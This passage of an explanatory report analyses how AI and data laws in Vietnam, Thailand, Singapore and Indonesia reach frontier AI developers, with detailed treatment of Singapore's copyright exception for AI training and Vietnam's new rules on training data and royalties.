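# How AI and data rules in Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia affect frontier AI developers

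## The four countries and the points at which their rules reach a developer

Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, all members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), regulate artificial intelligence (AI) differently. Vietnam has a binding AI statute, Thailand has a draft of one, and Indonesia plans to act by presidential regulation. Singapore relies on its existing laws, a copyright exception for AI training and voluntary frameworks. None of the four is home to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the leading Chinese laboratories. But their people use those companies' products, their newspapers and websites supply some of the text used to train the models, and their governments compete for the data centres that run them.

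A few terms recur in these laws. An AI model is a trained program, and an AI system is a product or service, such as a chatbot, that contains one or more models. The provider is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its professional or commercial work.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

| | Main AI instruments | Binding? | Status | Lead body | Population | Working-age people using generative AI, early 2026 |
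|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Yes | In force since 1 March 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology | 102 million | 26.5% |
| Thailand | Draft AI Act | Would be | Draft; consultation closed 14 August 2026 | Electronic Transactions Development Agency (drafting); a national AI committee would supervise | 72 million | 12.4% |
| Singapore | Copyright exception; AI governance frameworks | Exception yes, frameworks no | Both in effect | Infocomm Media Development Authority (frameworks); no single AI regulator | 6 million | 63.4% |
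| Indonesia | Draft presidential regulations on AI ethics and an AI roadmap | Would be, with much self-assessment | Drafts, not yet issued | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | 286 million | Below 26.5% |

The population figures are United Nations estimates for 2025, rounded.

Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, lists two consultations on Thailand's draft bill. The first ran in May and June 2025, and the second, the latest step listed, closed on 14 August 2026. The bill would put an existing national committee in charge of supervision.

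Indonesia's status is easier to get wrong because its officials have announced progress several times. In June, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reported that the ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president. On 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia* entry, the ministry announced that drafting was complete. But on 20 October, Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) described the ethics rules and the roadmap as still in preparation. CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that in November the ministry was also preparing regulation in response to attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In *Consolidation Without Completion* (2026), Hafiz Noer and Irfan Dwi Putra,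 fellows at Universitas Gadjah Mada, blamed the delay on slow coordination between ministries and expected both regulations by the end of 2026 if the ministries could agree.

A country without an AI statute still has binding law. Until the regulations arrive, Indonesia applies its electronic transactions law, its personal data law and various ministerial rules. Singapore deliberately takes a similar approach, which Han-Wei Liu, a law scholar at Singapore Management University, calls the "adjacent-law model": general and sectoral statutes are binding, and non-binding frameworks supplement them. In the abstract reproduced in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (Solum, 2026), Liu argues that passing a dedicated AI act is not a reliable measure of a state's capacity to govern AI. That is a good reason to read the "Binding?" column narrowly.

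Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft starts with anonymised data about use of its own software, then adjusts for device market share, internet access and population. These adjustments strongly affect the estimates for countries where most people go online by phone, so small differences between countries mean little, though large ones are probably real. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam posts second-highest AI adoption in Southeast Asia* (2026) draws on the same data. Vietnam ranks second at 26.5%, so Indonesia's share must be lower. Microsoft's second-quarter figures, which the Thai news site RYT9 reported in September 2026, were 64.3% for Singapore and 13.4% for Thailand.

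Percentages don't show the size of each market. If about two-thirds of each population is of working age, Vietnam has roughly 18 million users, Thailand 6 million and Singapore 2.5 million. Indonesia would have some 25 million even at half of Vietnam's rate. Singapore's users may well pay more per head, but a regulator's threat to cut off access would affect far more users in Indonesia or Vietnam.

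### From data to service

Suppose a developer in California sells a chatbot by subscription and an API that lets other companies build its model into their software. It trained the model on web text, including the archives of newspapers in Hanoi, Bangkok, Singapore and Jakarta. It has no office in any of the four countries, and it is considering renting computing power in the region for its next model.

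A developer starts by collecting articles with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves them. Saving an article makes a copy, and copyright law generally lets only the owner do that unless an exception applies. Each country's copyright law governs the copies made there. If the crawler saves a Jakarta newspaper's archive to a server in Oregon, the publisher's strongest claim is probably under US law. If the developer saves the archive to a server in Singapore instead, it can turn to Singapore's training-data exception, which lets people copy protected works to train AI without the owner's permission if they accessed the works legally.

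The archive also contains many people's names, and personal data law depends largely on whose information a company handles. Vietnamese rules may therefore apply to a profile of a Hanoi shopkeeper even if the copy is stored in Oregon. One download can fall under two bodies of law from two countries, only one of which depends on where the server is.

The next stage is training, in which thousands of chips process the stored text for weeks or months. The data centre needs its own copy of the dataset, so copying also takes place where the model is trained. Local law on land, electricity and permits applies to the site. Thailand, for instance, promised clearer rules for AI data centres in September 2026, with almost 50 sites in the pipeline, according to Gulf Times' *Thailand moves to tighten data centre rules* (2026). The United States also controls the export of advanced chips and can attach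 conditions to their use abroad.

AI statutes tend to apply at a later stage than this. The Thai draft would exempt research and development done before a product reaches anyone, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. On that reading, the Californian company could train in Thailand and sell elsewhere with few obligations under the Act itself. Indonesia's draft ethics regulation applies earlier. The January 2026 version covers data providers and AI developers as well as the companies that sell and run finished systems, according to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary.

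Most AI law applies at release, because that is when a product reaches the public. A statute may require a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that the system meets legal requirements before anyone uses it. The Californian company is plainly the provider of its own chatbot, but its role is less clear when another business builds on its programming interface. If a Bangkok bank uses the interface to build a customer assistant under its own name, the bank becomes the provider of that assistant and the Californian company is the supplier of the model. Whether the law applies directly to the supplier depends on how it is drafted. Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the Thai draft as covering developers, providers, deployers and platform operators, including offshore entities. Even where a statute applies only to the bank, the bank will want documents and warranties from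 its supplier, so the supplier takes on some of the duty by contract.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is harder to regulate. After release, the developer no longer controls who runs the model or where, so regulators can reach mainly the local companies that use it.

Once a developer is serving users, rules on online platforms impose duties to remove content, label it and register with a ministry. The state can also be the customer. In August 2026 Thailand launched TH-AI Passport, which gives citizens access to more than 30 models from over 14 developers on one platform and aims to reach up to 5 million people (Xinhua, *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups*, 2026). A developer in such a scheme reaches Thai users through a government contract, and the draft Act would let the national committee dictate terms in contracts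 for AI services to government agencies.

Finally, the company stores its users' account details, payment records, and conversations that may contain medical or business secrets. Rules on sending personal data abroad apply to this data, as do data localisation rules, which require companies to keep or process certain data inside the country.

The developer has more freedom at the start of this sequence than at the end. It can choose where to copy data and train models, so it can go elsewhere if one country's law is awkward. The rules at the end depend on where users live, which the developer can't choose, so it can avoid them only by not serving those users.

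### How a rule binds a company with no local office

A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to companies based abroad. Lawmakers usually achieve this by tying a duty to effects within their own country. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the Thai draft would apply to any AI development or deployment that affects people in Thailand, wherever it takes place and whether or not the provider has a physical presence in the country. European data protection law works similarly, and states have long applied competition law to foreign cartels that raise domestic prices.

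Such a clause is hard to enforce, because a Thai official cannot inspect a server in Oregon or seize money from a bank in California. So legislators turn to people and companies inside their own country. They can require a foreign provider to appoint a local representative who answers for it. The Thai draft does this, in some cases with no limit on the representative's liability. They can also put legal duties on local customers, who pass them on to the provider, or order internet providers to block the service.

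For a frontier developer the last of these matters most. The highest fine in the Thai draft is 5 million baht, about 150,000 US dollars, which is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. Losing 6 million potential customers and the banks and ministries that built on its interface would matter more. That threat is weaker, though, if the country needs the product more than the company needs the country. Noer and Putra argue that Indonesia's heavy reliance on foreign AI tools and cloud services limits how far national jurisdiction reaches, and that a strict regime could end up "overly ambitious yet ultimately unenforceable".

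### Three expectations about what the rules change

People who write about these laws tend to assume one of three outcomes. Each assumption leads to different predictions, so it helps to set out in advance what each outcome would look like.

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity in a country because its rules are lighter or clearer. If developers do this, datasets and training runs should turn up in Singapore, where the copyright position is favourable, and the moves should follow changes in the law. Products might appear first in the lightly regulated countries and late or never in Vietnam. The Californian developer would build its news dataset on Singaporean servers, and paying extra to do so would be convincing evidence of arbitrage. If a company rents the cheapest available chips and they happen to be in a country with favourable rules, its location is not evidence that the law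 influenced it.

Governments and business lobbies believe some version of this. In July 2026 Thailand's digital minister invited foreign technology companies to build and test AI there, and offered a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for trials (Xinhua, *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub*, 2026). Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that credible AI governance is central to Indonesia's ability to attract sustained investment. But that is an argument for clear rules, and clear rules can also be strict. Vietnam's statute should deter developers who want light rules, but those who want predictable ones should prefer Vietnam to Indonesia, where the rules were nearly ready in the summer and are still not final.

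Some apparent arbitrage involves rules other than AI law. Noer and Putra describe the Indonesian island of Batam, 40 minutes by ferry from Singapore, as a cheaper alternative for data-centre operators as Singapore tightens its data-centre regulations and runs short of supply.

Norm diffusion is the spread of a practice or standard from one country or body to others. One legislature may borrow from another, or a company may adopt a practice for one market and then keep it everywhere. Diffusion through companies is the better known half of the "Brussels Effect", the idea that European rules become global because multinationals find a single standard cheaper. Among states, Liu finds that none of the four ASEAN systems he compares (Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore) reproduces the EU's AI Act. Each recombines shared concepts to suit its own institutions. Noer and Putra see the same in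 Indonesia's draft, which takes its risk tiers from Europe but leaves out most of the enforcement.

For frontier developers the company route matters more, but it is difficult to observe. If the Californian firm publishes risk assessments and reports serious incidents in Vietnam, but already did both for European regulators, Vietnam's rules did not change its behavior. A practice would be evidence of diffusion from Southeast Asia if it began after one of these rules, no earlier European or American duty explained it, and it then appeared in the company's products elsewhere. Safety testing in Vietnamese or Indonesian that was later extended to other countries' languages would be a plausible candidate.

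The remaining possibility is that the rules have no effect on developers' main choices. Chips and electricity may decide where they train models, customers where they open offices, and language quality and demand what they release. Developers would then offer the same product, on the same terms and at about the same time, in all four countries, with no visible change around the dates on which laws took effect. Microsoft's figures fit this loosely. The share of Thais using AI grew by 36% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, while Thailand had only a draft law, and Vietnam's share grew by 25% as its statute passed and came into force. Microsoft credits much of Asia's growth to models that handle local languages better. But AI use is a poor measure of where a company trains its models or what safety work it does, and Vietnam's law was in force for only the last month of that period.

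Lobbying is weak evidence that the rules have some effect. Juwita reports that American technology companies lobbied the Indonesian government as its rules neared launch, and companies do not usually spend effort on rules they expect to ignore. But they may have been trying to prevent a precedent that larger countries could copy.

Vietnam offers the clearest comparison because its AI statute has a start date, and the Thai and Indonesian texts do not yet have one. If developers changed how they treat Vietnam after March 2026 but not how they treat Thailand or Indonesia, it would be hard to attribute the change to anything but the law. Nine months is a short period, though, so finding no change so far would be weak evidence about the next few years. The three expectations can also hold at different steps. The Californian developer might choose its training site on the price of electricity alone,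 prepare its news dataset in Singapore for the copyright exception, and write its first incident-reporting procedure because Vietnam required one.

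## Singapore's copyright exception for AI training

If the Californian developer saves its newspaper archives to a server in Singapore, it can rely on the exception in sections 243 and 244 of the Copyright Act 2021, in force since 21 November 2021. It needs this exception even for pages that anyone can read for free. The exception covers "computational data analysis". When Edwin Tong, the Second Minister for Law, presented the bill to Parliament, he gave the example of training an AI program without asking each rights owner for permission.

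Singapore already had a fair use defence modelled on American law, under which a court weighs factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. According to Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in Singapore*, the AI sector needed a specific exception because fair use was too unpredictable. Some developers abroad destroy the printed books they scan because it helps their case for fair use. Chee (2026), in *No need to destroy books in Singapore to legally use them*, reported experts' view that this is unnecessary in Singapore if the developer obtained the book legally.

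No Singapore court had interpreted the exception by March 2026, so the best guides to it are two documents from that year, neither of which binds judges. *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (Singapore Academy of Law, 2026), published by a body that serves the legal profession, analyses the exception clause by clause, following a roundtable with developers and rights holders. *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (Ministry of Law and Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS), 2026) gives the government's own reading.

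### What counts as analysis

Section 243 describes two activities: using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using a work as an example to improve how a program functions. The Act illustrates the second with the example of using images to train a program to recognise images. Training a language model fits the second description well, because the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. The definition begins with "includes", so other activities may qualify.

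Tong's own remarks to Parliament raise one doubt about whether the exception covers language models. He said this kind of analysis treats works as data points and makes no use of their expressive nature, which is the part that copyright protects. But language models do learn from expression, because they learn to predict word choice and word order. If a court treated the minister's remark as a limit, the exception would cover little of what frontier developers do. The Academy thinks a court would not, because the section contains no such limit and Singapore judges may not use a speech in Parliament to override clear words. It also points out that nobody could strip a novel of its protected phrasing before analysing it. The Academy's view seems right, because such a limit would also cast doubt on the Act's own example, a program that learns to recognise photographs and so has to process how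 they look.

In the view of the Ministry of Law and IPOS, the exception covers every type of machine learning, including generative AI. Some people argue that Parliament cannot have had generative AI in mind, because ChatGPT appeared a year after the Act. Others argue that developers copy works partly to generate output, which is a purpose other than analysis. The Ministry and IPOS reject both arguments and hold that the relevant purpose is the one at the training stage. They also confirm that the exception covers commercial training. The Act does not require a non-commercial purpose, whereas the equivalent British provision allows analysis only for non-commercial research.

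### The conditions on the copy

Section 244, which LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis* reproduces in full, permits the copying only on certain conditions.

The developer must make the copy for analysis, or to prepare the work for analysis, and must not use it for anything else. Preparation includes cleaning the text and splitting it into tokens, the short pieces that a model processes. The developer may also keep the copy, because the section treats storage as part of copying. It may not, for example, use stored news articles to run a service that shows them to readers.

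A developer relying on the exception may share the copies with others only to verify its results or for collaborative research or study related to the analysis. In *Computational Data Analysis Exception in Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 a Game Changer* (de Leon, 2021), a software industry representative praised even this much sharing as going beyond most similar exceptions elsewhere. The condition still suits the AI industry poorly. The exception does not protect a company that scrapes the web to sell datasets. If the Californian developer set up a Singapore subsidiary to collect text and send it to the parent company, the transfer might also break the condition, since the two are separate legal persons. The developer would have to argue that they were collaborating on research.

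The Academy raises the same problem for outsourcing. A business that hires a specialist to train a model on its collection usually has to hand over copies, and the section does not clearly allow that. The Academy proposes an amendment to let a developer supply copies to someone analysing them on its behalf. Frontier developers train their own models, so this would mostly help smaller firms and the contractors they hire.

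The developer must also have lawful access to the version it copies from. The Act gives bypassing a paywall and breaching a database's terms of use as examples of access that is not lawful. Access must be lawful at the time of copying, so if the crawler saves an article while it is free, the developer can still train on it after the publisher puts it behind a paywall.

The last condition is that the version the developer copies from must generally not infringe copyright. A developer that does not know about the infringement keeps its protection, even if it was careless. However, a developer that copies from a "flagrantly infringing online location" loses protection if it could reasonably have known what kind of site it was using. A developer may also knowingly use infringing copies where this is necessary for a purpose that the government has prescribed.

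Breaking a condition removes the defence but is not itself an offence. The copyright owner can then sue for ordinary infringement. Shook Lin & Bok's *Singapore's Creative Industry grapples with GenAI* (2026) lists injunctions and damages among the remedies.

### Why owners cannot contract out

A publisher cannot avoid the exception by banning AI training in its terms of use. Under section 187, a contract term is void insofar as it shuts out or narrows the exception, even indirectly, and section 188 stops publishers from getting around this by choosing a foreign law to govern the contract. Tong justified these rules by arguing that the exception could shrink drastically or disappear if contracts could modify it. He also argued that analysis works better on complete data, and that gaps in the data could produce bias.

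A contract term that restricts training is void if it controls how people use a work, but a term that controls how they reach the work can be valid. A developer that breaches a valid access term can lose the exception, which requires lawful access. The two kinds of term are hard to separate on the web, because a crawler reaches a page by copying it. The Academy suggests that "non-commercial computational data analysis only" would be a direct restriction and void, while a duty to get written permission before any copying may be an indirect restriction. A ban on entering the non-public areas of a site looks more like a rule about access. But the Academy admits that the line may be difficult to draw online, and that many limits on access will indirectly restrict training.

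### Four sources for one dataset

Suppose the developer runs its crawler from Singapore and wants text from four places.

The first is a news site that anyone can read but that refuses AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers a site does not want and the pages they should avoid. The Ministry of Law and IPOS state that compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The file is also not one of the access control measures that the Act forbids people to circumvent. The developer can therefore ignore the refusal and still rely on the exception. Putting the refusal in the site's terms would probably not help the site, because section 187 would make it void. To keep the crawler out, the site has to block it, for example through a service such as Cloudflare. A developer that disguised its crawler to get past the block would have a much weaker claim to lawful access.

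A developer may also want to train on a newspaper archive behind a paywall. If it bypasses the paywall, it loses the exception and also faces a separate claim for circumvention. If it buys a subscription, its access is lawful, and a clause in the subscription against AI training would be void. The government nevertheless maintains that owners can charge for access for AI training. It is not obvious how a publisher could charge developers more than ordinary readers if it cannot forbid readers to train. In practice, the publisher would probably need to set a technical limit on how many articles one subscriber can open, then sell bulk access separately.

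The hardest case is a recipe site whose terms allow only personal use and do not mention AI. Commercial training is plainly not personal use, but the developer can argue that the term indirectly restricts the exception and is therefore void. It can also argue that the term governs use, so breaching it does not affect whether access was lawful. The site would answer that it grants access only to people who accept the term. The developer's arguments look stronger, because the Academy would treat an express limit to non-commercial analysis as void, but the government lists this kind of term as unresolved.

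Singapore's exception would not cover books copied from a famous pirate site, because a frontier developer could hardly show that it had no reason to know what the site was. In the United States, Anthropic has to pay US$1.5 billion in a copyright case over pirated books, according to *Can copyrighted works be used to train AI?* (Chee, 2026). If a crawler picks up a few pirated chapters that someone posted on an ordinary forum, Singapore's exception still covers the copies unless the developer knows about them.

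### The 2026 consultation

The consultation opened on 26 August 2026, and the paper set a deadline of 22 October. EconoTimes' *Singapore Reviews AI Copyright Rules as Artists Set Limits on Their Work* (2026) reported on 1 November that the consultation would close on 5 November. If that is correct, the government extended the deadline. As of early December, neither agency appears to have published the submissions or a decision.

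The paper proposes no amendment. It defends the exception, explains how the government reads it, and asks where the reading needs support. On training, the open questions are mostly about access and contracts:

- Does access in breach of any contract count as unlawful, or only a breach of a database's terms?
- Do civil wrongs count at all, or only crimes?
- Can a site enforce terms that ban access by unofficial routes, or that ban automated copying heavy enough to cause an outage?
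- Can it enforce terms that never mention training, such as personal-use and confidentiality clauses?

The agencies also ask who should settle these points: the courts, Parliament or the writers of non-binding guidance.

The Academy's report, which raised the questions about unlawfulness, found a weakness in the lawful access condition. A Singapore court has described breaching a contract as a person's prerogative, provided the breach is not also a crime. On that view, a breach is a private wrong for which the other party can sue, and is hard to call unlawful. The Act's illustration about database terms suggests otherwise, but an illustration in a Singapore statute cannot change the meaning of the provision it illustrates. If a judge accepted this argument, a developer could break a database's access terms, pay damages and still claim the exception. The Academy proposes adding a sentence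 that deems access in breach of contract not to be lawful, unless section 187 makes the breached term void.

The government does not accept that the gap exists. The Ministry of Law and IPOS consider that breaching an enforceable contract term may make access unlawful, and they warn that limiting unlawful access to crimes would substantially narrow the safeguard. But they acknowledge the uncertainty and seek public comment on the Academy's wording. They ask no specific question about its outsourcing proposal.

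The government wants developers to respect robots.txt and similar tools, and asks how it can encourage this. It intends to keep these signals non-binding because technology changes faster than legislation can.

Singapore has also declined to weaken paywalls. Copyright law separately prohibits circumventing access controls, subject to exceptions that the government reviews from time to time. The Ministry of Law's *2024 Public Consultation on Prescribed Exceptions in Part 6 Division 1* (2024) invited evidence for keeping or adding to these exceptions, and one idea was an exception for text and data mining. The software and information industry association SIIA (2024) opposed it. The government now says the outcome affirmed that copyright owners can rely on paywalls and passwords, and can charge for access for training. Singapore Statutes Online's *Copyright (Access Control Measures — Prescribed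 Exceptions) Regulations 2024* (2024) run from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2028, so developers can ask again before they expire.

### Liability for what the model produces

The exception covers only training, so if a chatbot reproduces a substantial part of a newspaper article for a user in Singapore, ordinary copyright law applies. IPOS takes the same position in its guide for the public, *How does Singapore law treat AI-generated content that may infringe copyright*.

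It is less clear who is liable when a model's output copies a protected work. The company that runs the model may have made the copy, or the user may have made it with the company's tool. *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI* (Singapore Academy of Law, 2026) treats the simplicity of the prompt as a relevant factor. In 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI responsible after its models reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. If only a long and elaborate series of prompts could extract the text, the user would be the more natural defendant.

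Even then the company might be liable for authorising the infringement. Singapore's Court of Appeal considers the company's relationship with the user, whether it could control and prevent the copying, whether it took reasonable steps to prevent infringement, and whether it knew or should have known that infringement was likely. Terms of service that forbid infringement help the company. Filters help too, and they can also stop a case from arising. In an American lawsuit against Meta, neither side's experts could get its models to produce more than 50 tokens from the claimants' books.

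Another argument is that the model itself is an infringing copy, because its parameters store some of the works it was trained on. This would matter a great deal to the Californian developer if it trained a model in Oregon and then distributed the weights openly in Singapore, since importing or selling infringing copies can also be infringement. The Munich court found that the models contained the lyrics. An English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion stored no copies, although the claimant had not argued that it did. The Academy thinks the answer depends on expert evidence about each model. It adds that a Singapore court might treat works stored in a model as permitted copies anyway, because the training-data exception covers storage. That argument is untested, and it fits the no-other-use condition poorly once the company sells the model.

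The Academy recommended no change to the law on infringement, and the government agrees that the existing principles are adequate. But the government has asked how courts should divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, and whether the answer changes when an AI agent does the copying. It asked partly because Singapore has so few copyright cases that courts could take a long time to settle these questions.

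### Rights holders and developers

Owners who want people to read their work but don't want it copied have the strongest complaint about the exception. A newspaper with a free website can stop AI training in Singapore only by blocking crawlers or restricting access to its articles, which also keeps out readers. European law lets owners opt out with a machine-readable rights reservation. In an exchange recorded in the Leader of the Opposition's *Safeguarding IP Rights of Creatives* (2025), the opposition cited the European rules and urged the government to consider regulating AI models.

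The Academy fairly presents the case for making robots.txt legally binding. Owners could publish openly and still control copying, and crawlers can obey a text file when they cannot interpret a contract. Its main reply is that this would be inconsistent, because Parliament made contractual bans on training void in section 187. It also fears that websites would refuse training by default and leave the exception with little effect. Both points are sound if section 187 is sound. But an owner who objects to robots.txt being optional is really objecting to section 187, and the Academy expressly chose not to reopen Parliament's policy choice.

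SIIA, whose members include companies that sell data, opposes section 187. It argues that AI has grown alongside a fairly free market in licences, so there was no need to restrict licensing. It also understands that Singapore's computer misuse law does not cover breaches of terms of service, which leaves data owners few tools once training bans are void. The government answers that owners can still use paywalls and passwords, and that licensing complements the exception. The point about licensing is partly true, because a licence can offer things the exception cannot, such as a clean bulk feed or permission to display articles. But owners have less bargaining power when developers can lawfully copy the openly available version for free.

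Creative First, which campaigns for the creative industries, calls rights holders' protection against piracy "exceedingly thin" because a developer that does not know a copy is pirated has little incentive to find out. Developers can reply that nobody can check the origin of billions of pages, and that the law requires reasonable care when they copy from the worst sites. That compromise is defensible for a web crawl, but harder to defend for a small, hand-picked collection of books, where checking is easy and the Act still requires only that the developer not know the copies are pirated.

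Copyright owners can enforce these safeguards, including the access and piracy rules, only if they learn where a developer got its text. Unlike the European Union, Singapore does not require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the consultation does not directly ask whether Singapore should.

Developers' main argument for the exception is certainty, and the text of the Act supports them. A company that meets the conditions knows in advance that it may copy, without having to predict how a judge will weigh the effect on book sales. There is less evidence that the exception has changed what companies do. The Ministry of Law and IPOS cite a description of it as a "game-changer" that gave businesses confidence to innovate. That description comes from de Leon's magazine article, published 16 days after the Act took effect, so it records an expectation rather than an observed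 effect. Vietnam has since adopted its own training-data exception, and Singapore's ability to attract training runs depends on chips and electricity as well as copyright.

The exception also gives developers less certainty outside Singapore. It covers foreign works, such as articles in a Jakarta newspaper, as well as Singaporean ones. But according to the Academy it applies only to copying done in Singapore, and a developer could probably not use it as a defence in a foreign court. A foreign owner would first have to show that some of the copying happened in its own country, which can be difficult. Getty Images dropped its English claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it could not easily prove that the training took place in England. To get the full benefit of the exception, the Californian developer would have to collect, clean and train on the text in Singapore, because American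 law would govern any copy it sent to Oregon.

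## Copyright and AI training in Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia

If the Californian developer gathers its text on a server in Vietnam, Thailand or Indonesia, local copyright law governs what it may copy, and Singapore's exception does not apply. Of the three countries, only Vietnam has a rule written for AI training. The rule is broad in the statute, but the implementing decree excludes most of what a company selling AI models would want to do.

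### Vietnam's statute

Vietnam's National Assembly amended the country's intellectual property law on 10 December 2025, and the amendments took effect on 1 April 2026, according to a law-firm summary on Conventus Law. Article 7(5) of the *Law on Intellectual Property 2025 (Amended), No. 131/2025/QH15* lets organisations and individuals use text and data for scientific research, testing and training AI systems. The material must be lawfully published and open to the public, and the use must not unreasonably affect the rights and interests of authors and owners.

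The article does not mention commerce, although an earlier version did. Việt Nam News' *NA weighs new rules on AI data use* (2025) reported that the bill, as it stood in November 2025, barred users from copying, distributing or commercially exploiting the original works in ways that harmed creators. Even that wording concerned selling the works, not selling a model trained on them. Trần Thị Thu Đông, a deputy who spoke for writers and artists, feared that developers would "harvest creative data en masse" and asked the Assembly to wait until Vietnam had studied other countries' laws.

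Businesses disagreed too. *Is Vietnam pioneering the legal framework for AI and IP?* (Le, 2026) reports that content producers wanted developers to ask permission first, while technology companies, which needed a lot of data, wanted free use. The country's leaders were counting on technology for rapid growth and wanted favourable conditions for technology companies. Le, a lawyer in Vietnam, sees their influence in the principle that the Assembly adopted. Le also sees caution in the article's final sentence, which requires any use of copyright works to comply with government regulations as well.

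That sentence governs nearly everything a language model learns from, because almost every article, book and photograph on the web is a copyright work. Stephens (2026), a former Time Warner executive who writes in defence of copyright, worried in *Vietnam's New IP Law* that the government might use the sentence to override the safeguards for creators. The government instead used it to add safeguards.

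### What the decree allows

The government issued its regulations on 6 April 2026, and they took effect three days later. Article 37a of the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 134/2026/ND-CP* (2026) sets six conditions, and a use must meet all of them:

- The work is lawfully published.
- The developer reaches it by lawful means and from a lawful source.
- The developer does not disable technological protection, such as a paywall.
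- The use is solely for research, testing or training, and is not for commercial purposes.
- The use does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.
- The AI system's outputs do not replace the works in the market or compete with them unfairly.

If the developer copies a Hanoi newspaper's archive to a server in the same city, the free articles meet the conditions on publication and access. Articles behind a paywall can meet them if the developer subscribes. Copies reposted by a pirate site fail, apparently even if the developer didn't know their source, because the decree, unlike Singapore's Act, makes no allowance for ignorance. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to a similar condition in the February draft, arguing that a developer often cannot know on what terms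 a site offers its content. It wanted the government only to encourage developers to avoid illegal sources. But Stephens calls Vietnam a known centre of film piracy, and a condition that excused ignorance would do little to protect copyright holders there.

The developer then fails the fourth condition because it is training a model for a subscription chatbot. Its purpose is commercial from the time it makes the first copy, so the exception never applies.

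Under Article 37c, anyone who trains an AI system on protected text and exploits it commercially must keep records, respect owners' reservations and pay royalties "from the time of use". It is less clear whether the developer must also get permission. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the February draft required commercial developers to get permission and pay royalties where the law demanded it. The final article mentions only royalties, "in accordance with the law". Since copyright law normally requires permission for commercial copying, a publisher would surely insist that developers still need it.

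A company can do more with the data in a research project before it owes royalties. Suppose its Hanoi researchers train a small model on the archive to study how models handle Vietnamese, and publish the results without selling anything. That use can meet all six conditions. If the company adds the same dataset to the training run for its paid chatbot a year later, Article 37c also requires royalties, even though the original training was lawful. Baker McKenzie calls this a "delayed-liability model". The words "from the time of use" could mean that royalties run from the commercial use or from the earlier research copy.

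### How much the developer would owe

Decree 134 sets no rate for AI training. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 287/2026/ND-CP* (2026), which applies from 1 September 2026, regulates royalties for works that the state paid for or whose rights it manages, including journalism. Users of these works generally agree on a price in writing with the agency that manages the rights, and the parties can choose a lump sum, periodic payments or payment for each use. Anyone who reuses a press article in this group must pay at least 20% of the royalty, according to Phan's *Từ 1.9* (2026).

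Nobody seems to have settled whether training counts as reuse of this kind. If it did, and if the royalty for a typical article were one million dong, an archive of a million articles would cost at least 200 billion dong, or about US$7.6 million. A frontier developer could afford that for one newspaper, though probably not for every source in its dataset. A start-up could not afford even one. The rate also suits training badly, because a particular article may matter to a reader but adds very little to a model. For works outside the state's control there is no set rate, and Baker McKenzie expects later guidance on how royalties will work.

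The duty to keep records would help copyright owners here. Users must retain their technical files and training data, and give the authorities information for checks or disputes. Singapore's law has nothing similar. But the decree leaves the details to AI law, and the rules on documenting training were still missing in April, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Artificial intelligence training policy must be clear* (2026).

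### A rights reservation with little to do

Article 37b lets owners refuse the use of their works for research, testing and training. They can put the refusal in metadata, technological protection or machine-readable rights information attached to the work, or publish it on the website of an authorised collective management organisation, a body that licenses works for many owners. BSA had urged the government to use industry standards such as robots.txt, but the decree does not mention robots.txt. It may not qualify because it is attached to a website rather than to a copy of a work.

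The article then provides that a reservation does not apply to a use that fully complies with Article 37a, so a reservation has almost no effect. If the Hanoi newspaper attaches a machine-readable refusal to every story, a university can still train a model on the stories, provided it has no commercial purpose and meets the six conditions. The Californian developer falls outside the exception if it trains its paid chatbot on the same stories and, on the ordinary view of copyright, needs permission whether or not the newspaper refused.

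BSA's comments on the 26 February draft quote an access condition that excluded any work "restricted from use under Article 37b", so an owner's refusal would have taken the work out of the exception. The final text omits the quoted words.

Reserving rights would have a purpose if Article 37c let developers train commercially without permission as long as they paid. Owners who had not reserved their rights would then have to accept royalties, while those who had could refuse to allow training. The article's wording gives this reading some support, because it requires commercial users to pay and to respect reservations but does not mention permission. The rest of the law is evidence against it. Vietnam's intellectual property law lists the uses that require payment but no permission, and the provisions that the decree cites when it describes that group do not include AI training. Unless a court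 or ministry decides that payment is enough without permission, Baker McKenzie's conclusion that owners keep "meaningful control" over training overstates their position.

Paywalls still protect publishers' pages, because Article 37a forbids disabling them. So for non-commercial training, a Vietnamese publisher is in much the same position as a Singaporean one and has to restrict access to its pages to keep crawlers out.

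### Training judged by what comes later

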